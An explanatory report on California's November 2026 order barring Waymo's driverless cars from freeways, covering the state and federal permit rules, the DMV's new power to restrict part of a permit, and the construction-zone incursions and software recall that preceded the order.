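# California's November 2026 order barring Waymo's driverless cars from freeways

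## What the order did and who licenses driverless cars in California

On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, from operating or testing its driverless cars on any freeway in the state. The DMV found that Waymo's driverless freeway driving posed an "imminent hazard to public safety", which allows it to act without the usual 30 days' notice. Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into stretches of freeway closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The order became public on 17 November, and Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) includes the DMV's explanation. Waymo's service on city streets continued. The company also chose to stop driverless freeway rides in other states while it reviewed its cars' performance.

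### Waymo and its cars

Waymo began in 2009 as the Google Self-Driving Car Project. Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns it (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*). Customers call a car through an app, and it drives itself to them and then to their destination. In January 2026, Waymo reported to a state regulator that it was providing more than 450,000 paid driverless trips a week across California, Arizona, Georgia and Texas (*Advice Letter 0004*). By November, it was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Sataua's *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (2026).

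Freeways were a recent and still limited part of that business. Waymo offered driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, or 13 according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). Both list the same five places where the cars also took freeways: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The order covered the first two, which are in California.

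An automated driving system, made up of sensors, computers and software, steers, accelerates and brakes the car, monitors the road, and decides how to respond to the objects it recognises. The passenger picks the destination. If the system fails or the trip cannot safely continue, the car has to reach a stable stop, which regulators call a "minimal risk condition". On a city street the car may pull over to the kerb, but on a freeway it can end up stationary beside fast traffic or in it.

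People are still involved remotely. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's testing regulations, distinguishes two remote jobs. A remote assistant gives information or advice to a car in a situation it cannot handle, or sets it a new goal, but does not steer. A remote driver steers and brakes in real time. Sataua reports that Waymo's remote support staff can step in when a car runs into trouble. Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies automated vehicles, told her that for this reason he would call the cars "highly automated" rather than autonomous.

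Emergency crews also depend on the remote staff. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* contains the companion rules for commercial service. Since July 2026 it has required a company seeking permission to run a driverless taxi service to certify that police and firefighters can reach its remote staff within 30 seconds, and that those staff can immobilise a car or help to get it moved. Remote staff can help only after somebody or something notices the problem, so if the software mistakes a closed lane for an open one, the car may never ask for advice.

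### Who regulates what

Two California agencies license Waymo. The DMV decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, and which ones. It approves an application once the company's evidence and testing convince it that the cars do not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. It licenses Waymo as a charter-party carrier, a category that also includes limousine firms.

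According to CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), a company that wants to sell driverless rides must already hold the DMV's permit for commercial use, and must also insure the cars and write a Passenger Safety Plan. The plan covers matters such as how riders find the right car, how they reach a person during the trip, and what happens if someone hostile approaches. The CPUC leaves the quality of the driving to the DMV.

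Both agencies approved Waymo's expansion to San Diego. The DMV approved a larger territory for the company, including San Diego and Sacramento, on 21 November 2025. Waymo applied to the CPUC on 28 January 2026. San Diego's public transport operator protested that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, that taxi firms would suffer, and that cities should have a say. CPUC staff rejected the protest. They considered taxi competition and local control general policy questions that belonged in a different proceeding, and whether the cars could drive safely a matter for the DMV. They approved the expansion on 14 August 2026, almost nine months after the DMV had.

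Waymo needs approval from both agencies, so the DMV alone can stop it. The CPUC did not have to act for the November order to apply to paid rides, because its licence requires the DMV's. Cities have no comparable power. In the San Diego case, Waymo pointed out that the CPUC had already declined to give them a veto.

The federal government regulates the vehicle as a product. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) enforces national vehicle safety standards and can exempt a design from them, such as a car without a steering wheel. It also requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles and oversees recalls, in which a manufacturer must fix a safety defect in every affected vehicle nationwide. Waymo had a recall in June 2026, which eWeek covered in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*.

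Rules that the California DMV adopted in April 2026 also require companies to send it their crash data, whichever permit they hold, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators. The state cannot waive a federal standard or run a nationwide recall, and the DMV has no authority over a Waymo in Phoenix. But the DMV, not NHTSA, issues the permits, so the state can take a car off a road without first establishing that the car has a defect in the federal sense. A manufacturer that files a defect report with NHTSA must send the DMV a copy the same day.

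### The DMV's three permits

The California DMV issues one permit for testing with a person in the driver's seat, one for testing without one, and one for "deployment", which means running the cars on public roads outside a testing programme. Waymo holds all three, according to the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025). The dates below come from Waymo's filing and the DMV.

| Permit | Driver's seat | Fares | Waymo's permit dates from | Restricted by the November order |
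|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivered testing | Trained test driver, ready to take over | No | 2014 | No |
| Driverless testing | May be empty | No | October 2018 | Yes |
| Deployment | May be empty, if the DMV has approved driverless operation | Yes, with CPUC approval | September 2021 | Yes |

Companies may carry members of the public in test cars but can't charge them, so the deployment permit is the commercially important one, and few companies obtain it. According to the California State Assembly briefing, 36 companies held a permit to test with a driver in June 2026, and only six had ever received a permit to test without a driver. According to the same briefing, Waymo's cars drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers on board.

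Newcomers must now get the permits in order. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that require a maker of ordinary-sized cars to complete 50,000 miles of testing at each stage before it moves to the next. The company must also submit a "safety case", a structured argument, with evidence, that its vehicles and operations are safe. Waymo obtained its permits years before those requirements existed.

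The DMV placed the freeway restriction on both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, as the local news site MyNewsLA reported in *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). If it had restricted only the deployment permit, Waymo could have kept sending empty cars onto the freeways as tests. The order did not change Waymo's drivered testing permit, which covers any public road in the state. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so it can keep collecting freeway experience while the restriction lasts.

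### How a permit can lose its freeways

A driverless permit covers only the system's operational design domain, meaning the roads, areas, speeds, weather and hours that the company designed the system for and in which the DMV allows it to drive. The company describes this domain in its application and must certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside it.

Waymo's January 2026 filing reproduces the domain then in force for its deployment permit. The domain covers freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads and other roadways, along with parking lots and driveways, at all speed limits and at all hours. It includes rain and fog but excludes driverless operation where snow or ice has built up widely on the road. Two maps show the permitted territory, one for Northern California and one for Southern California.

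Because the domain is itemized, the DMV can remove one item and leave the rest. Removing freeways from the road types does not change the maps, hours or weather, so a Waymo can still cross San Francisco at midnight in the rain. A permit can also allow freeways but not city streets. On the DMV's March 2025 list, Mercedes-Benz has a deployment permit for freeways and highways only, in daytime, at up to 40 miles per hour.

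Some press reports were unclear about which roads the order covered. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, describes a ban on all California highways, but the DMV's statement refers to freeways. In California's traffic law, "highway" means public roads generally, and Waymo's own domain lists highways and freeways separately. A literal ban on highways would have ended the city service as well.

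Waymo can also limit its cars' driving without an order. In its filing, it reserves the right to change the operating limits of some or all of its cars at any time, for example in certain weather or around certain road features. Waymo voluntarily paused freeway driving in other states and can resume it there at any time, but it now needs the DMV's agreement to resume in California.

### Closures, incursions and traffic breaks

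An operational design domain describes roads by type and place. It does not cover conditions on a particular night, which are the subject of the DMV's complaint. Route 101, the freeway down the San Francisco Peninsula, was within Waymo's domain, but crews had closed part of it to all through traffic on 5 November.

A construction closure is a lane or stretch of road closed to traffic so that crews can work there. An incursion is a vehicle's entry into such a closure, whether or not it causes a crash. Incursions are dangerous because people on foot and standing machinery may be in lanes built for high speed. The DMV based its finding on "recurring incursions" into zones where workers, vehicles and equipment were present, according to a statement quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo says that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the recent incursions on Route 101.

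State rules already require an applicant for a deployment permit to certify that it has a process for updating its maps as the physical surroundings change, using reliable public information where appropriate. But a map can be out of date by the time a road crew has put out its cones, and the car then has to recognise the closure from its sensor data.

A traffic break poses a different problem for the software. Patrol cars from the California Highway Patrol (CHP), the state police force that patrols the freeways, slow or hold back all the traffic behind them to make room ahead, for instance while somebody clears debris from the lanes. There may be no cones or signs, and the road in front can look empty. The software has to detect from how the patrol cars are driving that it is not supposed to pass them, as a human driver would.

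## How the DMV gained the power to restrict part of a permit, 2018 to April 2026

Before 2026, no DMV rule provided for barring a company from freeways while letting its city service continue. The DMV could suspend or revoke a permit, or ask the company to cut back voluntarily. New rules approved on 28 April 2026 introduced the operational restriction, which narrows a permit without withdrawing it. The DMV restricted Waymo a little over six months later.

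### The 2018 rule on suspending permits

California's first rules for cars with nobody in the driver's seat took effect in April 2018. *Suspension or Revocation of Permit*, then section 228.20 of Title 13 of the California Code of Regulations, gave the DMV two ways to take away a deployment permit.

Under the slower process, the DMV could suspend or revoke the permit after giving 30 days' written notice. It could do so if the company failed to maintain the required insurance or other financial cover, gave incorrect or misleading information in its application, did not report a change to that information within 10 days, or broke any of the deployment rules.

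The faster way was to suspend the permit immediately. The DMV could do this on any of six grounds:

- The DMV had suspended or revoked the company's licence as a vehicle manufacturer, distributor or remanufacturer.
- The company had deployed cars with autonomous functions that it had not disclosed in its application.
- The company had misrepresented information about the safety of its technology.
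- NHTSA had determined that the technology disabled a safety system required by federal law.
- The cars had an open federal recall related to the autonomous technology.
- The DMV had determined from the cars' performance that they were "not safe for the public's operation".

The last ground did not require a crash, an injury or any particular number of incidents, so the DMV could already act quickly. But it had little power to restrict only part of a permit, because the rule provided only for suspension and revocation. A suspended company had to stop deploying the affected cars until the DMV verified that the company had corrected the problem.

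The recall ground came closest to a partial measure, because the suspension applied only to the recalled vehicles. A company with two kinds of car could have kept one running. But that helps little when a whole fleet runs the same faulty software, and it did not let the DMV limit the cars' roads, hours or number.

By June 2026 the DMV had used these powers against only two companies, according to the California State Assembly briefing. The first was Pony.ai. The DMV withdrew its permit after a test car hit a centre divider and a traffic sign in October 2021. NHTSA later traced the crash to rare rounding errors, which had made the driving system misjudge its location data and switch itself off less than 2.5 seconds before the impact. Only three vehicles had the fault, and NHTSA accepted that Pony.ai had corrected the code straight after the crash. The company was driving in California again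 by late 2022, but with a safety driver.

### Cruise in 2023

The second company was Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In January 2023 the county's transportation authority told the CPUC about a series of 911 calls over driverless cars that had blocked traffic or driven erratically. Some of the unplanned stops had lasted for hours. The DMV did not require companies to report such stops, and it learned of them from the news and social media.

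In August 2023 the CPUC allowed Cruise to run a commercial service around the clock. Within days, Cruise cars blocked emergency crews and stalled at intersections, and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV could have suspended Cruise's permit but instead asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed.

In the more serious incident, on 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and fled. The pedestrian landed in the path of a Cruise car, which stopped but then started moving again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. A dispute followed over what Cruise had shown the DMV, because the company had allegedly paused its video of the crash before the dragging.

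On 24 October, about three weeks after the collision, the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit with immediate effect. It suspended the deployment permit on two of the six grounds in the 2018 rule, that the cars were not safe for the public's operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It suspended the testing permit because of an unreasonable risk to the public. Cruise kept its permit to test with a person in the driver's seat.

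The Assembly briefing calls this action a revocation in one place and a suspension in another. It was a suspension, and the 2018 deployment rule did not allow an immediate revocation. The difference mattered little to Cruise because it never regained permission to run cars without a driver. General Motors later stopped funding the taxi service and used the technology for driver assistance in private cars.

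The August agreement was much like an operational restriction, because it reduced the number of cars and left the rest of the service running. But it depended on Cruise's consent, which the possibility of a suspension probably helped to secure. If Cruise had refused, the DMV would have had to either stop the driverless service, a far bigger step than the change it wanted, or let the full fleet keep running.

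The case also shows a weakness of partial measures. Halving the number of cars on the road reduced the chances of something going wrong but didn't change how each car drove, and the October collision happened after the cut. The DMV also came to believe that Cruise had misled it, a problem that limits on roads or hours would not have addressed. It might well have suspended the permits even if it had had a milder option.

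Neither the Assembly briefing nor the DMV's explanation of the proposed rules shows that Cruise caused the rule change. The briefing notes that the new enforcement tools "mirror" the voluntary measures of August 2023, but that comparison does not explain why the DMV wanted them. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons*, which accompanied the proposed rules, names no company in its passages on restrictions. It mentions Cruise elsewhere, in the case for making companies report cars that get stuck. The DMV recalled there that it had received reports of stopped driverless cars in 2021 and 2022, and that in December 2022 NHTSA had opened an investigation of Cruise over such stops.

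### The proposal of April 2025

In 2023, the DMV held two workshops on new rules and two roundtables for police, firefighters and other emergency workers. It published a draft for informal comment on 30 August 2024 and a formal proposal on 25 April 2025. The power to restrict part of a permit was a small part of the proposal, which also opened the state to driverless heavy trucks and added the staged permits, minimum test mileage and safety cases that new applicants now face. California DMV (2025) said no other state explicitly prohibited driverless heavy trucks.

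| Date | Step | What happened to the restriction power |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2025 | Formal proposal, with written comments until 9 June | The DMV proposed it for testing and deployment permits |
| 10 June 2025 | Public hearing in San Francisco | Thirty people spoke on the whole package |
| 3–18 December 2025 | Comment period on the first revision | The DMV clarified when it must lift a restriction |
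| 21 January–5 February 2026 | Comment period on the second revision | No further change |
| 28 April 2026 | Approval | It became part of the adopted rules |

The DMV's main argument was that its existing authority allowed "only a complete cessation of operation on public roads". It wanted "incremental enforcement measures" for incidents that did not warrant a full suspension or revocation. It argued that companies would benefit too, because the DMV could make sure they were fixing a problem without shutting them down.

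The DMV reasoned that it could restrict only the part of a company's operation that had gone wrong, by limiting where, at what times of day, in what weather or with how many cars the company could operate. It could also require a safety driver or support worker in the car. The Assembly's summary of the adopted rules includes road type among the possible limits, and the DMV used that kind of limit against Waymo in November.

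Restricting part of a permit works best when the problem is limited to a part of the service that the DMV can separate from the rest, as seems to be the case with trouble on freeways. The DMV could not isolate a general failure to recognise pedestrians in this way, because there are pedestrians in every district and at every hour.

The power to restrict part of a permit also meant the DMV could step in earlier and over smaller problems. It had taken permits from only two companies since 2018, perhaps partly because the consequences were so severe. For a company, the change lowers the risk of losing the whole service but may raise the risk of losing some of it.

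The proposal also changed the conditions for acting immediately. The old performance ground let the DMV suspend a permit if the cars were not safe for the public's operation. The proposal reworded that ground to refer to an "imminent hazard" and would let the DMV restrict or revoke a permit at once as well as suspend it. The DMV said the new term would make clearer which incidents needed a faster response and matched thresholds that the US Department of Transportation already used.

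### What Waymo and San Francisco asked for

The DMV received 80 written comments on the proposal by the June deadline, from members of the public, vehicle makers, trucking firms, unions, disability groups, city agencies and others.

Waymo supported the new enforcement framework but asked for more protection against mistakes, according to the summary of its comments in the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026). It wanted "imminent hazard" to be the only standard for immediately restricting, suspending or revoking a testing or deployment permit. It also wanted the DMV to base each finding of imminent hazard on "data or evidence", to create an objective record that someone else could review.

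Waymo's most detailed request was for a fast appeal: a hearing within 10 to 15 days of an immediate order, a reasoned decision within five days of the hearing, and a right to challenge that decision in a California court. It considered the state's ordinary administrative procedure too slow and warned that an unjustified shutdown could severely damage a company's finances and reputation. It cited faster procedures at the federal trucking, aviation and railway regulators and at California's public health department.

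The DMV adopted little of what Waymo requested. It kept "imminent hazard" for the reasons it had already given, and its list of later revisions shows no change to the term's definition. It made only minor edits to the sections on restrictions and hearings, and did not add the "data or evidence" requirement or Waymo's timetable for hearings.

Companies did better on how restrictions are lifted. Manufacturers had complained that the proposal gave them no clear way back onto the road after they submitted evidence of a fix. The DMV responded by specifying that it "shall lift" a restriction on a deployment permit once the company has satisfactorily addressed the deficiencies. This wording obliges the DMV to lift the restriction, although the DMV still decides whether the fix is satisfactory.

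Waymo also objected to the rule that an open recall could justify an immediate suspension. It argued that the rule conflicted with federal law and with NHTSA's long-standing practice, and that the DMV should instead discuss the defect with the company. The DMV did not make that change in its revisions.

Manufacturers also commented that they would not have enough time to investigate an incident properly before answering the DMV's questions. The original proposal gave a company 72 hours to answer a first request for information and 10 business days to answer a fuller one. Failure to respond could lead to a restriction, suspension or revocation of its permit. The DMV replaced both deadlines with a duty to make a good-faith effort to respond within a reasonable time, but it kept the right to demand a quicker answer when an incident is serious, specifically when there may be an imminent hazard.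 It also kept failure to respond as a reason to act against the permit.

The argument over crash statistics bears most directly on the later dispute about freeways. Waymo proposed that companies report their collisions in comparison with human drivers' records. The DMV accepted that such comparisons can be valuable for a company with enough cars on the road. But it rejected the proposal, partly because small fleets have too few crashes for a statistically meaningful comparison, and partly because analyzing a whole fleet's past crashes would not give it the "near real time oversight" it needed. It preferred reports on system failures, stuck cars and hard braking. A company can have a very good overall crash record while its cars repeatedly make one dangerous mistake, and the DMV wanted data that could reveal the mistake before it caused many crashes.

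Waymo's complaint about cost also mainly concerned these reports. It estimated that the proposed rules would cost it tens of millions of dollars over the first two years and millions a year after that. The DMV had estimated that the reporting requirements would cost manufacturers $5.8 million in the first year and $6.8 million a year afterwards. The DMV then dropped several of the requirements that Waymo had criticised, including annual renewal of testing permits, individual permits for remote assistants, and reports of every time a test driver or the system switched off autonomous mode.

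In a letter written with the city's police and fire departments, the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency supported the restriction power as a tool for "performance issues that may not warrant suspension or revocation" (SFMTA, 2025). But it worried that the DMV might lack the information to use the power well. A company might have trouble in only some counties, and the DMV had traditionally collected only statewide mileage. Without county mileage, nobody can tell whether a county with many incidents has unusually bad driving or just a lot of driverless cars.

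The agency therefore asked for mileage by county, and separately for cities of more than 500,000 people. For state and interstate highways that do not also serve as local streets, it asked only for a statewide total. That total would at least have let the DMV compare the number of freeway incidents with the miles driven. The final rules require companies with a deployment permit to report their total mileage every quarter.

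San Francisco also warned that the safety case requirement could prove ineffectual, because the DMV would require a safety case with each application but had set no measures or thresholds for it to meet. In reply to comments about safety cases, the DMV said that no single safety standard exists for automated driving and that it wanted each company to explain the standards and methods it had chosen. This leaves the DMV a good deal of discretion when it approves a service, which makes its power to correct the decision later more important.

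### When the restriction power took effect

In its second revision, the California DMV made no further changes to the sections on restriction, suspension or hearings for either kind of permit, according to its section-by-section *Statement of Reasons for the Second Modified Regulatory Text*. The wording approved in April 2026 was therefore the wording the DMV had settled by December 2025, apart from small corrections.

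When the California DMV announced the approval on 28 April 2026, it said that some provisions took effect immediately and that it would phase in others over the following months. It did not say which group included the power to restrict permits, but the delays it specified were all for other requirements. Companies with testing permits had 120 days before they had to start reporting system failures, stuck cars, mileage and hard braking, which put the start in late August. The requirements for dealing with emergency crews applied from July. The power to restrict permits therefore appears to have taken effect on 28 April 2026.

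The new reports from commercial services took longer to arrive because companies with a deployment permit first had to file them after the first full calendar quarter under the new rules. The rules took effect in late April, so that quarter ran from July to September. Reports were due on 30 September and 31 December, so only one round had fallen due when the DMV restricted Waymo's freeway driving on 11 November.

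## Freeway rides, the May 2026 incursions and the first recall, November 2025 to October 2026

Waymo had been selling driverless freeway rides for five and a half months when the DMV gained the power to restrict part of a permit, on 28 April 2026. Its cars had driven into freeway construction closures in Phoenix six times that month. Three weeks later, seven of its cars drove into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on a single day. Waymo then took its driverless cars off freeways nationwide and recalled the software. It began bringing passengers back to freeways in late July.

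### The launch in November 2025

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public on 12 November 2025 in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* describes Waymo as the first company to run a driverless taxi service on freeways in the United States. Customers chose a freeway preference in the app, and the car then took a freeway if it would make the trip substantially faster. Only selected riders had the option at first, according to KGO's *Waymo self-driving cars to hit Los Angeles, San Francisco Bay Area* (2025).

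Waymo had prepared by driving its employees and their guests on freeways for more than a year, according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called driverless freeway driving "easy to conceive, yet hard to truly master". In the launch announcement, quoted in *Waymo robotaxis take to the freeway for the first time* (James, 2025), Waymo cited millions of miles of freeway driving and said it had worked closely with safety officials.

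Freeways made longer trips practical. On the same day, Waymo extended its Bay Area service south from San Francisco to San Jose and its airport, creating a 260-square-mile territory. CBT News reported that Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the Bay Area, 700 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix at the time.

On 21 November, nine days after the launch, the DMV greatly expanded the area where Waymo could operate. Waymo had been limited to the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose in the north, and mainly to the city of Los Angeles in the south. The new area covered the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California down to the Mexican border, CBS News reported.

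Waymo already had permission to drive on freeways before that decision. Its January 2026 filing shows that the road types and speeds in its permit had stayed the same since an earlier DMV approval on 17 March 2025. As far as the DMV was concerned, Waymo could therefore have sold freeway rides about eight months before it did. But the decision extended the permit to a larger territory, which contained many more miles of freeway. Waymo said in the filing that it completes a validation process before it starts driverless operation in any new area.

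### Six incursions in Phoenix

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) is the fullest account of what went wrong in spring 2026. It is Waymo's own version of events, because federal rules require a manufacturer to describe a defect and how it came to light.

One Waymo drove into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April, and five more did so on 19 April. Each car failed to recognise signs saying a ramp was closed and drove past them. Road crews had planned these closures, so in principle Waymo could have known about them before the cars set out.

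Waymo's internal Field Safety Committee began reviewing the incidents on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until the company had made operational changes, including improvements in how it learned of and responded to freeway closures. Waymo did not specify in the report which freeways this first restriction covered or when it ended. CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk* describes it as narrower than the May restriction. Waymo's cars were driving on Bay Area freeways on 18 May.

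### Seven incursions in the Bay Area

On 18 May, seven Waymos entered Bay Area freeway lanes where construction was under way. This time the cars were already on the freeway, rather than coming in by a closed ramp, and drove through gaps in the row of cones that crews had used to close the adjacent lane.

*Trapped in a haywire Waymo* (Johns, 2026) includes a passenger's account of what was probably one of these trips. Elliot Slade was riding towards San Francisco on Route 101 in May when, about five minutes into the journey, the car reached a construction zone. He said it tried to merge into other lanes, then drove into the zone. "There were signs. There were lights. There were cones," Slade said, adding that the car "sped up straight away" after passing through them. A highway patrol car then began to chase it.

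Waymo says none of the April or May incidents caused a collision or an injury, but Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* that one passenger had expected to die and that Waymo gave the passenger three free rides.

The incursions in Phoenix and the Bay Area add up to 13, which many news reports gave as "more than a dozen". The true number may be higher, because Waymo wrote that its committee had also considered "other events", which it did not describe. Twelve of the 13 happened on two days. A human driver who misreads a row of cones usually makes that mistake alone, but cars that run the same software are likely to all make the same mistake in the same situation unless someone at the company notices and redirects the fleet.

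The total is also of little use for estimating how often Waymo's cars made errors per mile or per closure they passed, because Waymo did not include its freeway mileage or the number of construction zones its cars had handled correctly in the recall report.

### Who restricted Waymo in May

DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman, explaining the November order, told KQED that the latest incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed similar incidents on 18 May. The wording doesn't make clear who imposed those restrictions, and a reader could easily take them for an earlier DMV order.

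Waymo's Field Safety Committee met on 19 May, the day after the incursions, and restricted freeway driving until the company could find and address the causes. In its letter acknowledging the recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), the federal regulator, NHTSA, wrote that Waymo had "modified the scope of vehicle operations to restrict freeway driving". Waymo told Quartz (2026) that it had "voluntarily restricted freeway operations" and had notified state and federal regulators.

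The May restriction therefore appears to have been Waymo's own decision. There is no sign of a DMV order or a formal agreement between the agency and Waymo. This conclusion rests heavily on Waymo's account, since NHTSA's letter draws on what the company had told it. The DMV may have made an informal request, as it did when it asked Cruise to halve its fleet in 2023. But in November the DMV did not claim to have imposed the earlier restrictions, though that would have strengthened its case.

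The DMV could have issued a formal order. By 18 May it had held its new power for three weeks, and a few weeks later Waymo had an open federal recall, which the DMV's rules treat as a possible reason for an immediate suspension. Waymo's driverless cars were already off the freeways, so an order would have changed little on the road at first, but Waymo would have needed the DMV's agreement to return. Without an order, the company could decide for itself when its cars were ready.

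### The first nationwide pause

Waymo made the pause public on Thursday 21 May, two days after its committee met. It stopped freeway rides in all four regions that had them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. City-street service continued there, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. This meant slower trips for passengers. SFist (2026) warned that a Waymo could no longer take them to San Francisco's airport by freeway over the coming holiday weekend.

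When Waymo announced the freeway halt, it had also just suspended all service in Atlanta and several Texas cities because of severe weather, after some of its cars had driven into flooded areas. *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service* (Tolomia, 2026) covered the two measures together. They are easy to confuse, but they responded to separate problems.

The flooding had already led Waymo to recall nearly 3,800 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), dated 6 May, Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. The June recall, the first over freeway construction zones, was Waymo's second in just over a month, as Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) noted, and its sixth overall by Popa's count.

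Waymo first responded to both problems by restricting the conditions in which its cars drove while engineers worked on the software. It had already excluded some situations in which a car was more likely to encounter deep water on a fast road. For the construction zones, it excluded freeways altogether, which suggests that it had no reliable way to keep the cars out of closures while letting them use the rest of the freeway network.

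### The June recall

Waymo took three weeks to move from the pause to a recall. Its Safety Board, a second internal body, reviewed the problem on 1 June and asked for more information about how the cars performed around construction zones. On 8 June it decided to issue a recall. Waymo notified NHTSA on 12 June, and the agency acknowledged the recall on 17 June.

The recall covered 3,871 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation automated driving system. It included only those that could drive on freeways without a person in the driver's seat. Waymo estimated that 100% of them had the defect, meaning that their software might lead them to enter a construction zone, whether or not they had already done so.

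Waymo owns every affected vehicle, so it had no customers to notify and could update the cars' software remotely. The recall still put the defect on the public federal record and legally required Waymo to describe its remedy.

Waymo described the defect as a car's tendency, in certain circumstances, to enter a freeway construction zone and drive through it at speed. It said the car might be failing to recognise the zone, "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both.

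### How a driverless car recognises a closure

A driverless car has several chances to avoid a closed road, and the two reasons belong to different stages of the process.

The first chance to avoid a closure comes before the car arrives. Road authorities announce many closures in advance, and a company can mark them on its maps and plan routes around them. This fails if the announcement is missing, late or wrong about which lanes are closed, or if the company does not pass the information on to its cars.

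The car must then recognise the closure from its sensor data. There may be a "ramp closed" sign or an arrow board, which is a large panel of flashing lights that directs traffic out of a lane. Cones or barriers mark the edge of the closed area. The software has to identify these objects and work out what they mean together. It should steer around a single cone, which may have fallen off a truck, but treat a row of cones as a boundary, even if the gaps are wide enough for a car.

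The software has to choose a path as well as recognise the boundary. It constantly compares possible movements, and it has to avoid slow vehicles, debris and merging cars as well as the closed lane. If it gives too little weight to the closure, it may detect the cones correctly and still rate the empty lane behind them as the safest place to go.

If the car does enter, it can still limit the danger by detecting where it is, slowing down or stopping, and getting help from remote staff.

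Waymo explained its remedy in more detail in an amended report sent to NHTSA on 2 July. The table lists the failures described in the two reports alongside the changes Waymo made.

| Stage | What went wrong in April and May | What Waymo changed |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the route | Cars in Phoenix headed into closures that crews had planned in advance | Better identification of planned construction zones, and measures to keep cars out of them |
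| Recognising the closure | Cars in Phoenix missed ramp closure signs; cars in the Bay Area may not have recognised the zone | Better recognition of freeway construction zones |
| Choosing a path | Cars in the Bay Area may have put avoiding other hazards first | More appropriate priority for construction zones over other hazards |
| Driving inside the zone | Cars could continue at speed | Lower speed, better response to emergency vehicles, and more scope for remote staff to help |

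The Phoenix failures are fairly clear. The cars did not avoid closures that were known in advance, and they did not recognise the signs when they got there. The Bay Area failures are harder to explain because Waymo did not say how many of the seven cars failed to recognise the zone and how many recognised it but gave it too little weight. It also did not name the "other freeway hazards" or mention arrow boards. Slade described a car that tried to merge before it went through the cones. That car may have recognised the closure but taken the closed lane because it could not find a gap in the open ones. It might also have behaved the same way if it had not recognised the closure at all.

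The two faults also call for different fixes. Better recognition requires software that can identify more kinds of closure, in more kinds of light and layout. Changing priorities involves a trade-off, because a car that treats every cone as a wall may brake hard or stop in fast traffic for one stray cone, which could cause the kind of crash the original priorities were meant to prevent.

The Bay Area incidents also show the limits of Waymo's first response. After Phoenix, the company had concentrated on closures of the freeway and how its cars learned of them. A month later, its cars made a different error, crossing a line of cones from an open lane. The June remedy addressed all four stages.

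The car would slow down and respond better to emergency vehicles "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone", so both safeguards depended on an ability that had failed in some of the earlier incidents. Neither would take effect if a car did not recognise a construction zone even after entering it. The improved response to emergency vehicles also might not help in a traffic break, like the one in November, if there was no construction nearby.

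### The return to freeways

Waymo began sending out the new software on 16 June, and by 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had it. The company began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, four days before the update was complete and a little over five weeks after its committee had stopped them.

Paying passengers had to wait until 29 July, when Waymo announced that it was gradually resuming freeway rides, starting in Phoenix that day, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). Miami, Los Angeles and the Bay Area were to follow soon. Waymo did not say in the amended report who, if anyone, was in the cars between late June and late July. It may have spent those weeks testing freeway driving without the public, as it had in the year before the original launch.

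Waymo said it was resuming freeway driving across its whole service area, "including areas with construction", in a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Waymo Returns to Freeways After Recall*. The company was relying on the new software and its operational changes. It also had a commercial reason to return, since some riders had reported switching to services such as Uber while its cars were off the freeways.

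Waymo's conditions for the return mostly concerned access. Riders had to join an interest list in the app and wait for approval. Even then, Waymo reserved the right to choose a route that avoided the freeway for reasons it knew in advance, such as heavy traffic or, presumably, a planned closure.

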